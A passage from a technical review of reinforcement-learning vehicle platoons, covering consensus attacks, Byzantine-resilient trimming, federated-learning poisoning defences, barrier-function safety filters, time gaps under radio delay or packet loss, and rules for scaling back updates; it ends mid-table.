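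Frequent averaging also spreads errors quickly. In the simple model above, ten rounds of averaging take one second at this rate. Without local correction, the fifth vehicle would then have 83% of a lasting error in the first vehicle.

The direction in which vehicles share updates determines whose error can do the most damage. In a platoon that shares from front to back, an error in the first learning vehicle reaches every vehicle behind it, through both the updates it shares and the way it drives, while an error in the last vehicle affects no others. Sharing between platoons can also carry an error to a vehicle many kilometres away, too far to be affected by another vehicle's bad braking.

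### How one agent can take over the average

The first learning vehicle in such a platoon influences the others without being influenced by them. An attacker can gain the same one-way influence in a network where all members are supposed to average with one another. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) prove in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a single agent can take over the whole network's learning this way.

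In one reinforcement learning method, agents try to maximise their team's average reward while keeping their individual rewards private. Each agent estimates that average and keeps a critic, which estimates the total future reward. At every step, it adjusts both estimates using its own reward and sends them to its neighbours. It then replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. This averaging spreads information about the private rewards, and each agent uses the resulting estimates to improve its policy.

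The attacker simply skips the averaging. It learns from its own reward, which it may invent, and sends the resulting estimates to its neighbours in the normal format. The proof has three main steps:

- All the estimates stay within finite limits.
- The attacker's estimates settle at the values that fit its own reward, since nobody else influences them.
- Averaging removes the disagreement between the agents over time.

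If all the agents end up agreeing and the attacker has ignored the others, the others must have moved to the attacker's values. Their policies then improve the attacker's objective instead of the team's. In a platoon, a truck that counted only its own fuel use could train the other trucks to drive in ways that save it fuel.

The honest agents also learn from their own rewards, but this doesn't protect them. The proof makes their local learning steps shrink towards zero, a standard condition for such algorithms to settle, while the averaging weights stay above a fixed minimum. In the platoon model above, this corresponds to letting c fall to zero, at which point each vehicle takes on all of its predecessor's error. By the same reasoning, agents that kept learning at a constant rate would resist a complete takeover, but the attacker could still greatly change what they learn.

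A fault can have the same effect as the attack. If a vehicle's receiver fails but its transmitter still works, the vehicle stops averaging in the others' updates but keeps sending its own. If the fault lasted, the other vehicles would come to optimise that vehicle's reward alone.

The theorem assumes exactly one attacker and estimates that are linear in a set of features common to all agents. It also assumes that every agent observes the state of the whole system, which in a platoon would require radio messages. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta tested the attack with neural networks on five agents in a 6-by-6 grid, where each agent had to reach its own target cell without colliding. All five did so when there was no attacker, but when one of them was an attacker, only that agent reached its target. Driving on a motorway is very different from this task, but the mechanism in the proof doesn't depend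 on the grid.

### Discarding extreme values

One defence is to discard the most extreme values before averaging. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Besides skipping the averaging, their attackers, called Byzantine agents, can send different false parameters to each neighbour and act however they like.

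Let H be the largest number of attackers that the agents must tolerate. In the usual method, an agent sorts the received values of each parameter, discards the H highest and H lowest, and averages the rest. Trimming keeps each parameter within limits, but the parameters can still work badly together. In one example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in the same state, so the correct average is 2. A fourth agent keeps sending the same false parameters. Even with trimming, the honest agents' estimate of the average ends up above 3, higher than any honest agent's reward.

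The new method reduces each neighbour's message to a single number before trimming. For the critic, agent i calculates

εⱼ = φᵀ(vⱼ − vᵢ)/(α·‖φ‖²)

where vⱼ is the parameter vector from neighbour j, vᵢ the agent's own vector before its latest update, φ the list of features that describe the current state, and α the step size. If the two agents agreed beforehand, εⱼ is exactly the amount by which neighbour j's latest experience differed from its critic's prediction. The agent trims these numbers, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own critic. It does the same for its estimate of the team reward. An attacker may send a long list of false parameters, but only one number derived from it counts.

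Suppose an agent's own number is −0.2 and it calculates −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 5 for its four neighbours, where the 5 is for an attacker. The plain average of all five numbers is 0.9. With H = 1, the agent discards the largest number above its own (5) and the smallest below it (−0.3). The remaining three numbers, including its own, average −0.07, which is close to the average of −0.13 for the four honest agents.

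Figura, Lin and colleagues tested this on five agents in a grid, with H set to 0 (no trimming) or 1. In separate scenarios, one agent ignored the others, sent constant parameters, or deliberately worked against the team. The honest agents performed poorly in all three scenarios without trimming and learned nearly optimal policies with it. The constant-parameter scenario is especially relevant to poor radio links, because a vehicle that keeps reusing the last parameters it received from a neighbour has the same input as if the neighbour were sending constant ones.

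The theoretical guarantees are somewhat weaker than these results suggest. They cover linear estimates, while the experiments used neural networks whose hidden layers still relied on parameter-by-parameter trimming. The honest agents' policies converge only to a region around a local optimum, and only if the attackers' behaviour eventually settles. The bound on the remaining error in the honest agents' critics and reward estimates grows with the differences between their rewards. Local rewards in a platoon differ by position, so some error would remain. A common team reward would remove this error, but the vehicles would need to communicate by radio to calculate it.

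Trimming also does not stop an attacker from affecting the other vehicles through its behaviour. The honest agents learn the policy that works best given how the attacker acts. If a Byzantine vehicle brakes erratically, they can at best learn to cope with its braking.

### Whether a platoon has enough links

The guarantee requires at most H attackers and a (2H + 1)-robust network, so tolerating one attacker requires a 3-robust network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member that receives messages from at least r members outside that group.

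This condition is strict for a platoon. If one group is a single vehicle and the other is all the rest, members of the larger group can receive messages from only one vehicle outside their group, so the single vehicle must receive messages from at least three others. This applies to every vehicle, including the first and the last.

In the arrangement described earlier, the leader sends to every member and each member sends to the vehicle behind it. Most followers receive messages from two vehicles and the leader receives none, so this arrangement does not meet the condition. One-way sharing of the kind Boin and colleagues used also does not meet it, because the first learning vehicle receives nothing.

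Four vehicles are not enough even if they can all hear one another, because when they are split into two groups of two, each vehicle has only two others outside its group. Five vehicles can meet the condition, but checking the possible groups shows that at most three of the 20 one-way links between them can be missing. To tolerate two attackers, a platoon needs at least nine vehicles, each hearing at least five others.

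The links must also keep working while the vehicles learn. A truck in the line of sight or a jammer could block a fourth link in the five-vehicle platoon, and the guarantee would no longer apply. An attacker inside the platoon therefore benefits from a poor radio link even if the attacker's own messages get through.

Trimming may still block an attacker when these conditions fail. Suppose a vehicle receives parameters only from its predecessor and uses H = 1. It discards the predecessor's value whether that value is above or below its own. This protects the vehicle from false parameters, but only because it no longer learns from other vehicles. It therefore loses the benefit of sharing, which improved the result from −3.44 to −2.65 in the two-vehicle tests by Boin and colleagues.

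### Sharing a model over the platoon's radio link

A central server avoids the need for many links between neighbours because each vehicle needs to connect only to the server. *Enhancing Vehicular Platooning with Wireless Federated Learning* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the platoon's leader the server and simulates the radio link that Boin and colleagues left out.

In each round, the leader broadcasts a common model, and every follower trains a copy on its own data. Only some of the followers can send their results back, because the available frequencies are limited. With 20 followers and four sub-channels, for example, each follower sends its results once every five rounds on average. The leader averages the results it receives, giving more weight to followers with more data.

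A reinforcement learner decides whose turn it is. It takes into account the strength of each follower's radio link, the time since the follower last contributed and a measure called model drift:

drift = ‖ωₙ − ω‖/‖ω‖

Here ω is the common model and ωₙ is the version that follower n has trained. A follower whose drift exceeds a threshold is supposed to be excluded from the average, to defend against poisoned updates.

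Wu and colleagues simulated platoons with 10, 20 and 30 followers. They added up the time since each follower last contributed to the shared model, and report in their results section that this total was 15–25% lower than with other methods, though their abstract claims an improvement of up to 45%. The shared model also needed 20 to 30 fewer rounds to become accurate.

This shared model sorts images of the surface of Mars into soil, bedrock, sand and large rocks, while a conventional formula controls the gaps between vehicles. A wrong update could therefore make a follower mistake sand for bedrock, but could not make it brake late. The study provides evidence about how hard it is to share a model by radio, but not about the safety of learned vehicle-following. Sharing is hard even with most of the network frozen, because the vehicles have to compress changes to 2.1 million parameters into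 about one million bits, less than half a bit per parameter.

The reported results include no attack, so the drift threshold has not been tested as a defence. It would limit the harm from any single round. If a model may drift by 1% and the leader averages four followers equally, one attacker can move the common model by at most 0.25% in a round. But an attacker who always pushes in the same direction could move it by about 25% in 100 rounds if the honest followers' updates did not counteract this.

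Drift is also a poor test of whether an update is right. Wu and colleagues show that it is proportional to the size of a follower's gradient, so it measures only how much the follower's data would change the model. In a platoon that shared driving policies, the only vehicle to have experienced an emergency stop might exceed the threshold because it had learned something important.

The adaptive version of the screening threshold loosens as training settles, which helps an attacker who waits. The formula for choosing followers is also supposed to give excluded ones a probability of zero, but as printed it sets their score to zero and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities. Because the exponential of zero is 1, an excluded follower can still be chosen. If it competed with one eligible follower whose score was −1, it would be chosen 73%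 of the time. The simulation code may handle this correctly.

### Poisoned updates at a central server

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on attacks against federated learning servers, distinguishes agents that manipulate their training data from agents that manipulate the updates they send.

An agent can poison data by acting at random, which makes its experience useless for learning. It can poison updates by sending random noise or by calculating the false update that moves the average furthest. With plain averaging, one such agent can distort the result.

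The defence in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* divides the agents into groups. It guarantees that an agent will behave much as it did before the attack, as long as the number of malicious agents is less than half the number of groups. If each agent belongs to only one group, an attacker can corrupt at most one group, so this limit leaves most groups unaffected.

A platoon of ten vehicles in five groups can tolerate two attackers. Splitting it into ten groups of one would raise the limit to four, but each vehicle would then have no others in its group to learn from. Larger groups let each vehicle learn from more experience but reduce the number of attackers the platoon can tolerate. Meeting this condition doesn't require each vehicle to receive updates from several others, as trimming between neighbours does, but every vehicle still has to trust the server. If the platoon's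 leader is the server, an attacker who controls the leader can send any model to every vehicle.

A platoon also breaks an assumption behind much federated reinforcement learning, because its vehicles share a road and their actions affect one another. In the standard form, as Boin and colleagues explain, each agent acts in its own isolated environment. Suppose the third vehicle in a platoon brakes erratically but sends the server small, ordinary-looking updates. The honest fourth vehicle has to cope with the braking, and learning from that experience produces large updates to its policy. A filter that rejects large updates would then exclude the fourth vehicle and keep the third.

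## Limits on what a learned policy may do

Discarding suspicious updates makes a vehicle less likely to learn something dangerous, but can't rule it out. Engineers therefore also want to limit what the vehicle does, whatever its policy has learned. Many reward designs try to do this by penalising collisions. A safety filter instead checks each command before it reaches the engine or brakes, and changes any that would break a safety condition.

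### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

A follower that maximises its expected reward trades off penalties against other rewards. Suppose a crash subtracts 10 points and following more closely adds 0.002 points per step. Over a minute of 600 steps, the shorter gap adds 1.2 points, so it raises the expected reward as long as the chance of a crash in that minute is below 12%, ignoring the rewards the follower loses after a crash. A penalty of 10,000 points lowers this limit to 0.012%, which still allows one crash in about 140 hours of driving.

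The follower must also experience unsafe driving before it can learn to avoid it. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, trained a simulated truck in two ways. One version lost 1 point for coming too close to the vehicle ahead and 10 for a crash. It drove unsafely at first and improved with training. The other had a safety filter and never crashed or came too close, even during training. Once trained, the two had almost the same fuel economy on the motorway (9.31 and 9.30 miles per gallon) and kept similar distances. The filter's advantage was therefore in training, which takes place on the road if a vehicle learns while driving.

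Penalties also transfer poorly to new situations. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles on a roundabout or an intersection with three different safety penalties. They then tested the policies without a filter, on both the map used in training and the other one:

| What the penalty is based on | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
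|---|---|---|
| Time to collision and closeness to the lane edge | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Safety margin one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Safety margin if all vehicles brake to a stop | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The best penalty nearly eliminated collisions on the training map, but vehicles trained with it still collided more than once every two kilometres on the other map.

### A barrier function for one follower

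Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. Hailemichael and colleagues use the distance z to the vehicle ahead minus the smallest permitted distance z₀:

M = z − z₀

The safe set contains the states in which this margin M is at least zero. A follower can't change M directly, because its command changes its acceleration, which changes the speed difference, which changes the distance. As before, let w be the predecessor's speed minus the follower's, and a and a′ the accelerations of the follower and its predecessor. M then changes at the rate w, and w at the rate a′ − a. The filter imposes the condition

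a′ − a ≥ −k₁·M − k₂·w

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. Rearranging it gives an upper limit on the follower's acceleration:

a ≤ a′ + k₁·M + k₂·w

The limit falls when the margin shrinks, the follower closes in, or the predecessor brakes. Hailemichael and colleagues set k₁ to 0.2 and k₂ to 5. If a follower starts at its predecessor's speed and always obeys this limit, its margin shrinks by at most about 4% per second and never becomes negative.

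The filter then chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the policy's command. With one command and one upper limit, this is the smaller of the two. *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2023) uses a filter of this form for vehicles that merge behind one another.

Suppose two vehicles drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 14.5 m, z₀ is 2 m, and the vehicle ahead starts braking at 4 m/s². The limit is −4 + 0.2 × 12.5 + 0 = −1.5 m/s². If the policy outputs +0.5 m/s², the filter commands −1.5 m/s² instead. If the policy outputs −3 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged.

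The formula has the same structure as the hand-designed CACC controller near the start of this report. The filter is in effect a conventional controller that only sets an upper limit, and the policy can choose anything below it.

The mathematics holds only if the brakes can deliver whatever the condition requires. Hailemichael and colleagues therefore tested their constants in a simulated worst case, in which the heaviest truck drives downhill at top speed with full engine power while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the margin becomes negative, the engineer must choose other constants. In the motorway test, their truck was on average 74 m from the vehicle ahead, which is more room than a platoon vehicle would have.

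### Old data in the filter

The limit on acceleration contains a′, which radar can't measure directly. If the filter receives this value by radio, a late or false message changes the limit. Suppose the policy in the example always asks for more acceleration than the filter allows, and the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. Ignoring driveline lag and engine limits, the condition gives these results:

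| Value of a′ in the filter | Limit when braking begins | Margin left when the vehicle ahead stops |
|---|---|---|
| −4 m/s² (correct) | −1.5 m/s² | 9.8 m |
| 0 (message from before the braking) | +2.5 m/s² | 5.5 m |
| +4 m/s² (false) | +6.5 m/s² | 1.1 m |

The old value doesn't cause a crash because the filter also uses the speed difference, and radar soon detects that the follower is closing in. In the last case, the follower is still closing at 1.7 m/s when the vehicle ahead has stopped. If the distance and speed difference also came by radio, the filter would have no independent measurement to correct the error.

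A more cautious filter could assume the hardest possible braking whenever a message is missing. With a′ = −6 m/s², the limit in the example becomes −3.5 m/s², so a single lost message would make the follower brake hard. To hold its speed under this assumption, it would need a margin of 30 m, more than twice what it has.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee prove that their proposed filter is safe, but they assume reliable communication without delay. A proof of this kind therefore gives less assurance than it appears to when a platoon has a poor radio link.

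### A filter tested with delayed messages

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier-function filter with training on delayed messages. Its system, RSR-RSMARL, controls vehicles that change lanes and avoid obstacles on a highway, not platoons. A learned policy chooses an action, such as keeping the lane, changing lanes, braking or making an emergency stop. A conventional controller turns that action into a command, and the filter keeps the command within the safety condition. The filter adds distance to its safety margins to allow for old data.

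The simulation delayed messages by a fixed number of steps or by a number that varied between zero and five. Smith and colleagues report these results for 50 test episodes. Return is the total discounted reward, so higher is better:

| Version | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and delay training | 1 | 0 | 120.23 |
| Filter and delay training | 2 | 2 | 125.18 |
| Filter and delay training | 5 | 1 | 161.90 |
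| Filter and delay training | 0 to 5, varying | 0 | 139.71 |
| Random sensor noise in training | 2 | 10 | 95.07 |
| Filter, but no delay training | 2 | 15 | 75.65 |
| Delay training, but no filter | 2 | 42 | 28.84 |

At a delay of two steps, removing the filter did more harm than removing the delay training, but collisions came close to zero only with both the filter and the training in place. This supports using the delay-augmented policies described earlier alongside a filter, not instead of one.

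Smith and colleagues say that their filter provides formal safety guarantees, but vehicles using it still collided at fixed delays of two and five steps. Such guarantees hold only under their assumptions, and the extra margins were evidently not always enough. The return was highest at the longest fixed delay, which is hard to explain as an effect of delay. It may reflect differences between training runs, but they don't report how much the runs varied.

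Smith and colleagues then tested the trained policies, without further training, on one-tenth-scale cars on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval with up to two obstacles. The full system had no collisions in any condition. On both tracks, the version without a filter had one collision with no obstacles, two with one obstacle and three with two. The version without delay training had none, one and two. Smith and colleagues write that cars without the filter sometimes finished faster, but their results table shows the opposite when both used the same type of controller. With no obstacles on the three-lane track, cars without the filter took 36.8 s, compared with 34.2 or 34.8 s for the full system.

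The hardware test provides little evidence about long message delays, because messages took only 10 to 20 ms to arrive, while Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 ms in real vehicle networks. The test did expose the filter to old data, but mainly because the cars sent only five messages per second, so the data could be more than 200 ms old before the next message arrived. Smith and colleagues don't report how many trials each collision count covers.

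### The gap a filter must protect

A follower on a motorway needs enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. Let both vehicles travel at speed v. The vehicle ahead can brake at b₁ and the follower at b₂, which is no greater than b₁, and the follower starts braking δ seconds later. To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of at least

v·δ + (v²/2)·(1/b₂ − 1/b₁)

The first term is the distance the follower travels during the delay, as in the earlier braking example. At 25 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s adds 12.5 m. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower at only 5 m/s², the second term adds 10.4 m even with no delay. With the 0.5 s delay, the follower needs a gap of 22.9 m.

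A follower with a time gap of half a second drives 14.5 m behind the vehicle ahead, including the standstill distance of 2 m. Subtracting those 2 m and the 10.4 m for unequal braking leaves 2.1 m, which allows a delay of only 0.08 s. If the follower starts braking 0.5 s late, it hits the vehicle ahead after about 3.5 s, at a relative speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h).

The order of the vehicles matters a great deal. If the vehicle with the weaker brakes drives in front, a delay of 0.1 s shrinks the gap to its follower by only 15 cm, because the follower can brake harder and make up for the late start. A platoon could therefore order its trucks by braking ability, weakest first, though load, tyres and brake temperature would make that ability hard to judge.

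*Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) simulates emergency stops by six cars with unequal brakes. The cars drove at 30 m/s with a time gap of 1 s, and each car's braking limit came from a probability distribution for passenger cars. In 10,000 runs each for ACC and for CACC without packet loss, collisions were less likely and less numerous with CACC. Some cars using CACC still collided, although the time gap would have made a platoon of identical cars string stable. String stability assumes that each vehicle can brake as hard as its controller commands.

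### Time gaps when messages are late or lost

The time gap must also be long enough to keep ordinary disturbances from growing. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla, 2018) gives the minimum without messages as twice the largest driveline lag τ. When the lag is short, this is lower than the 1.46 s in the earlier ACC example, because engineers can choose the strength of the controller freely, whereas the example used fixed constants.

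Messages shorten the minimum, and packet loss removes part of the benefit. Vegamoor and colleagues derive the condition

time gap ≥ 2τ/(1 + γ·f)

where f is how strongly the follower reacts to the reported acceleration and γ is the share of messages that arrive. When a message is missing, their controller leaves out the acceleration term instead of reusing the last value.

Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*, treat messages that all arrive but are ℓ seconds old. A suitable controller exists if the time gap exceeds both ℓ/2 and

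2(τ + f·ℓ)/(1 + f)

With a lag of 0.5 s and f = 0.4, the two formulas give:

| Radio link | Minimum time gap | Distance at 25 m/s, with 2 m standstill distance |
|---|---|---|
| All messages arrive without delay | 0.71 s | 19.9 m |
| 80% arrive without delay | 0.76 s | 20.9 m |
| 40% arrive without delay | 0.86 s | 23.6 m |
| No messages arrive (ACC) | 1.00 s | 27.0 m |
| All arrive 0.1 s late | 0.77 s | 21.3 m |
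| All arrive 0.5 s late | 1.00 s | 27.0 m |
| All arrive 0.7 s late | 1.11 s | 29.9 m |

In the formula by Ma and colleagues, messages stop being useful when their delay equals the driveline lag. If the delay is longer, the follower can keep a shorter guaranteed gap by ignoring them.

Vegamoor and colleagues tested a six-vehicle platoon in which 40% of messages arrived. When the leader braked from 25 to 16 m/s at 9 m/s², gap errors grew towards the back of the platoon with a time gap of 0.75 s and shrank with 0.9 s. They conclude that a platoon with a poor link can keep using CACC if it lengthens its gaps, which would still be shorter than under ACC.

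This conclusion should be applied with care because the proof concerns the average over many runs, and a crash happens in a single run. The proof also multiplies probabilities, which assumes that successive message losses are independent, but the test used a radio model in which losses come in bursts. If a link worked perfectly for two minutes and then failed for three, 40% of messages would arrive, but the platoon would need the full ACC gap during those three minutes.

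Later work extends these results. *Stochastic Lp string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses* (2024) derives formulas linking the time gap to the probability of successful transmission for two patterns of packet loss. Xu and colleagues, who developed DCT-MARL, cite a 2021 paper by Vegamoor and others that gives a lower bound for combined delay and packet loss.

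### Falling back to adaptive cruise control

When messages stop altogether, the usual response is to switch to ACC and lengthen the gap. In the earlier example, the time gap grows from 0.5 s to 1.46 s, which adds 24 m at 25 m/s. A follower can add this distance in 16 s by slowing at 0.5 m/s² until it is 2 m/s slower than its predecessor, letting the gap grow, and then returning to the same speed. For about the first six seconds, its gap is shorter than the 22.9 m it would need to avoid a collision in an emergency stop with a half-second delay.

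The platoon is most vulnerable just after the radio fails, and a jammer can choose when that happens. Braking harder would open the gap sooner, but it would also create a disturbance while the followers are using a controller that amplifies disturbances at short gaps.

Widening the gaps is harder if the whole platoon loses its messages at once. If five followers each drive 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead, the last one drives 10 m/s slower than the leader, which could mean driving at 15 m/s on a motorway. If they widen their gaps one at a time, the last one finishes after 80 s. The leader could speed up to help, but it may not know that the others need more room if it receives no messages.

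A platoon could avoid this danger by always keeping enough distance to stay safe if messages suddenly stop. In the braking example, that means 22.9 m plus the standstill distance, or a time gap of about 0.92 s. This would sacrifice much of the benefit of platooning, since the radio was meant to allow a gap of half a second. Lengthening the gap as soon as packet loss begins to rise, as the formula by Vegamoor and colleagues suggests, is a reasonable compromise for congestion and gradual fading, but it doesn't help against a jammer that stops all messages at once.

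Xu and colleagues write that fallback modes such as switching to ACC, reusing old commands and interpolating old data often fail to guarantee stability and safety when many messages are lost. The 2017 attack simulations described earlier showed the same weakness in a controller that kept using an old acceleration value.

### When no safe action is left

A filter can also detect danger too late for any action to help. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee explain why this happens to filters that look only one step ahead, which typically allow the margin to shrink by a fixed fraction in each step. Suppose the fraction is 20%, a step lasts 0.1 s and the follower approaches a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s. The follower covers 2.5 m per step, so the filter permits full speed until the margin is only 12.5 m, but stopping at 6 m/s² takes 52 m.

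An alternative safety filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill right after the proposed action. It allows the action only if all safety margins would stay positive during this braking, and it also limits how fast the smallest margin may shrink. If the vehicles start in a state from which they can all stop safely, full braking always passes this test, so the filter always permits at least one action. In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, it prevented all the collisions that the unfiltered policies caused.

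For a platoon, this test means repeating the braking calculation at every step, using current speeds and each vehicle's braking limit. An old message would make the prediction start from the wrong state, and an overestimate of the follower's brakes would make it too optimistic. The filter would have to reject the half-second time gap if the brakes were as unequal as in the example and the follower took more than 0.08 s to react.

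When RSR-RSMARL finds no safe action, it makes an emergency stop. That may be sensible for a small car on a test track, but in a platoon the vehicle behind must then brake too, and it may have less room or weaker brakes. A filter that protects only the gap in front can keep its own vehicle from hitting anything but cause a collision further back by braking hard.

### What the filter hides from the learner

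A filter prevents many bad outcomes from which the policy would otherwise learn to drive better. In the barrier example, the limit was −1.5 m/s². Whether the policy outputs 0, +1 or +2 m/s², the follower brakes at 1.5 m/s² and receives the same reward. The critic's estimate then doesn't change with the policy's output, so dQ/du is zero and the policy update doesn't lower that output. Updates from other situations can still worsen the outputs that the filter overrides.

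Hailemichael and colleagues expect a learner to discover the limits over time and stop asking for unsafe actions. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee are less optimistic, because a policy can come to rely on the filter. They subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. For a follower that controls only its acceleration, the penalty is

ζ·Δt·|a − aₚ|/v_max

where aₚ is the acceleration that the policy requested, a the one the filter allowed, Δt the length of a step, v_max the top speed, and ζ a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Requests of 0 and +2 now earn different rewards, so the policy can learn to request less. Smith and colleagues also penalise interventions in RSR-RSMARL.

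On a poor radio link, a late or false message can trigger this penalty even when the policy's action was correct. The penalty in the intersection study by Fan and colleagues has the same weakness. A vehicle that learned on the road would need to identify which data caused each intervention before learning from the penalty.

Engineers can also record interventions separately from the reward. In tests by Smith and colleagues, the filter intervened 18.7% of the time without V2V messages and 11.4% with them. A rising rate can therefore mean that the radio link, the policy, or both are getting worse. Replaying the same recorded traffic with complete messages would help separate these causes, because a deteriorating policy would still output unsafe actions.

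## Rules for scaling back an update

A safety filter limits what a vehicle does, but bad data can still change its policy. Engineers can limit that change too. An ordinary policy update has the form

θ ← θ + α·g

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size and g for the direction that the data favour. Update scaling shrinks, skips or postpones this change according to how far the vehicle trusts the data. Several rules could do this, though the evidence for them as a remedy for bad radio data comes from problems other than platoons:

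| Rule | Effect | What the vehicle must measure | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller step | The step shrinks from α to w·α, with w between 0 and 1 | Link quality, or the longest delay | Noise and brief errors |
| Skipping | No update if g is too stale | How far θ has moved since the calculation of g | Rare, very long delays |
| Cap on policy change | Learning from a batch stops once the policy has changed by a set proportion | The probability of each action before and after | Sudden large changes from any cause |
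| Reliability weighting | A doubtful message counts for less | Whether the message fits the vehicle's own observations | False messages |
| Postponing | The update waits until its data are complete | Which messages are missing | Late messages |

If a rule uses a weight, that weight has to stay with the data. A follower like the one Boin and colleagues trained stores its experiences and draws batches of 64 from them later. If it only reduced its step while the radio link was poor, it would still store the bad experiences and train on them at full strength once the link recovered. It should instead save a weight wᵢ with each experience and use

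g = (w₁·g₁ + … + w₆₄·g₆₄)/64

The critic's updates need the same weights, because a wrong reward affects the policy through the critic.

### A smaller step

Suppose each update moves a parameter a fraction α of the way to the value that best fits the data. At ten updates per second, a fault that lasts 5 s affects 50 updates. With α = 0.01, the parameter moves 39% of the way to the wrong value in that time. A weight of w = 0.1 reduces the step to 0.001, and the parameter moves only 5% of the way. A step one tenth as large also reduces the typical error from random noise to about a third.

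A smaller step gives little protection against a lasting fault, such as an attacker always reporting a position 5 m too far ahead. It only slows the parameter's movement toward the wrong value. Even at α = 0.001, the parameter covers 99% of the distance in less than eight minutes.

The weight w can also fail to scale back the update when the neural network is trained with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If w multiplies the gradient before this division, a constant w cancels out, so w has to multiply the step that Adam produces.

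### Updates calculated from old parameters

A direction g can be out of date even if every measurement behind it is correct. For example, a server may calculate g from a vehicle's parameters and data, and by the time g arrives, the vehicle has already changed its parameters. Adibi, Dal Fabbro and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Delayed Updates*, analyse this case with the recursion

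θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α·g(θ(t−d), o(t−d))

where o is an observation and d the delay, counted in updates, which can vary. The learner is looking for θ*, the point at which the average direction is zero, but it receives only noisy samples of that direction. A critic that evaluates a fixed policy can face a problem of this kind.

Delay makes the learner overshoot, as it did with the follower that kept braking after it had matched its predecessor's speed. In the simplest case, without noise and with g = −θ, the recursion settles at zero only if

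α < 2·sin(π/(4d + 2))

The limit is 2 without delay, 0.28 with a delay of 5 updates and 0.0078 with a delay of 200.

Real observations are noisy, and successive ones resemble each other. A vehicle in dense traffic now will probably still be in dense traffic a second later. The mixing time t_mix measures how long this resemblance lasts. It is the number of steps after which the expected direction, given what the learner observed at the start, is close to its long-run average. (The permitted difference is proportional to α.)

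Adibi and colleagues prove that the recursion works if

α ≤ μ/(C·L²·max(t_mix, d_max))

where d_max is the longest delay, μ measures how strongly the average direction pulls θ towards θ*, L limits how quickly the direction can change with θ, and C is a constant. The expected squared distance from θ* after T updates is then at most a constant times

σ²·[exp(−2αμT) + α·L²·(t_mix + d_max)/μ]

where σ sets the scale of the noise. The first term is what remains of the starting error. The second is a lasting error that the learner can reduce only by taking smaller steps.

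The larger of the two times, the delay d and the mixing time t_mix, sets the speed. During a delay of d updates, θ can move a distance proportional to α·d, so the old direction can be wrong by a similar amount. Multiplying by the step size α gives an error per update proportional to α²·d, while the useful progress is proportional to α. Progress outweighs error only if α is small compared with 1/d. Mixing has the same effect, because the learner needs about t_mix updates to get a representative sample, and θ moves in the meantime. The sum of the two errors is at most twice the larger one, so the smaller time changes the speed by at most a constant factor.

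With a mixing time of 100 updates, a maximum delay of 5 leaves this limit on the step unchanged, while a maximum delay of 200 halves it. Earlier work on gradient descent with a constant delay shows that a better analysis could not remove this dependence on delay.

In the earlier platoon example, the worst oscillation had a period of about 17 s, or 170 decisions at ten per second. The mixing time on a road is probably at least that long, while a delay of half a second is only five updates. If so, ordinary radio delays should hardly slow learning from correct data. This reasoning assumes that observations arrive complete and correct, only late. It doesn't apply when a follower computes a new reward from an old position, because that reward is wrong even if the follower uses it immediately.

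### Skipping stale updates

Under the plain rule, a single delay of 200 updates during a journey forces the learner to take small steps throughout. It must also know the longest delay in advance to choose its step. Adibi and colleagues propose an adaptive rule that avoids both problems:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α·g(θ(t−d), o(t−d)) if ‖θ(t) − θ(t−d)‖ ≤ ε

θ(t+1) = θ(t) otherwise

Staleness here means the distance between the current parameters and those used to calculate g, not the time elapsed. A direction calculated a tenth of a second ago fails the test if the parameters have moved too far since then. In the theorem, the threshold ε equals the step size α.

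The change in the parameters adds an error of at most L·ε to any update direction that passes the test. Each accepted update therefore works almost like one without delay, and the limit on the step size depends on the mixing time but not on the delay.

The average delay d_avg matters because it limits how many updates the learner can skip. While it skips updates, its parameters stand still. Three steps after the last accepted update, for instance, a direction that is two steps old comes from exactly the current parameters, so the learner accepts it. A long run of skipped updates is possible only if the delays keep exceeding the time since the last accepted one. At most half of all steps can have a delay of twice the average or more, so such runs cannot fill the whole journey. In T steps, the learner makes at least

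T/(4·(d_avg + 1))

updates. With an average delay of three steps, that is at least 625 updates in 10,000 steps. The starting error then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αμT/(4·(d_avg + 1))).

This doesn't mean that the adaptive rule always learns faster. If each rule uses the largest step its theorem allows, the time needed to shrink the starting error is proportional to max(t_mix, d_max) under the plain rule and to t_mix·(d_avg + 1) under the adaptive one. With a mixing time of 20 steps and constant factors left out, two patterns of delay give opposite results:

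| Delays | Average delay | Plain rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
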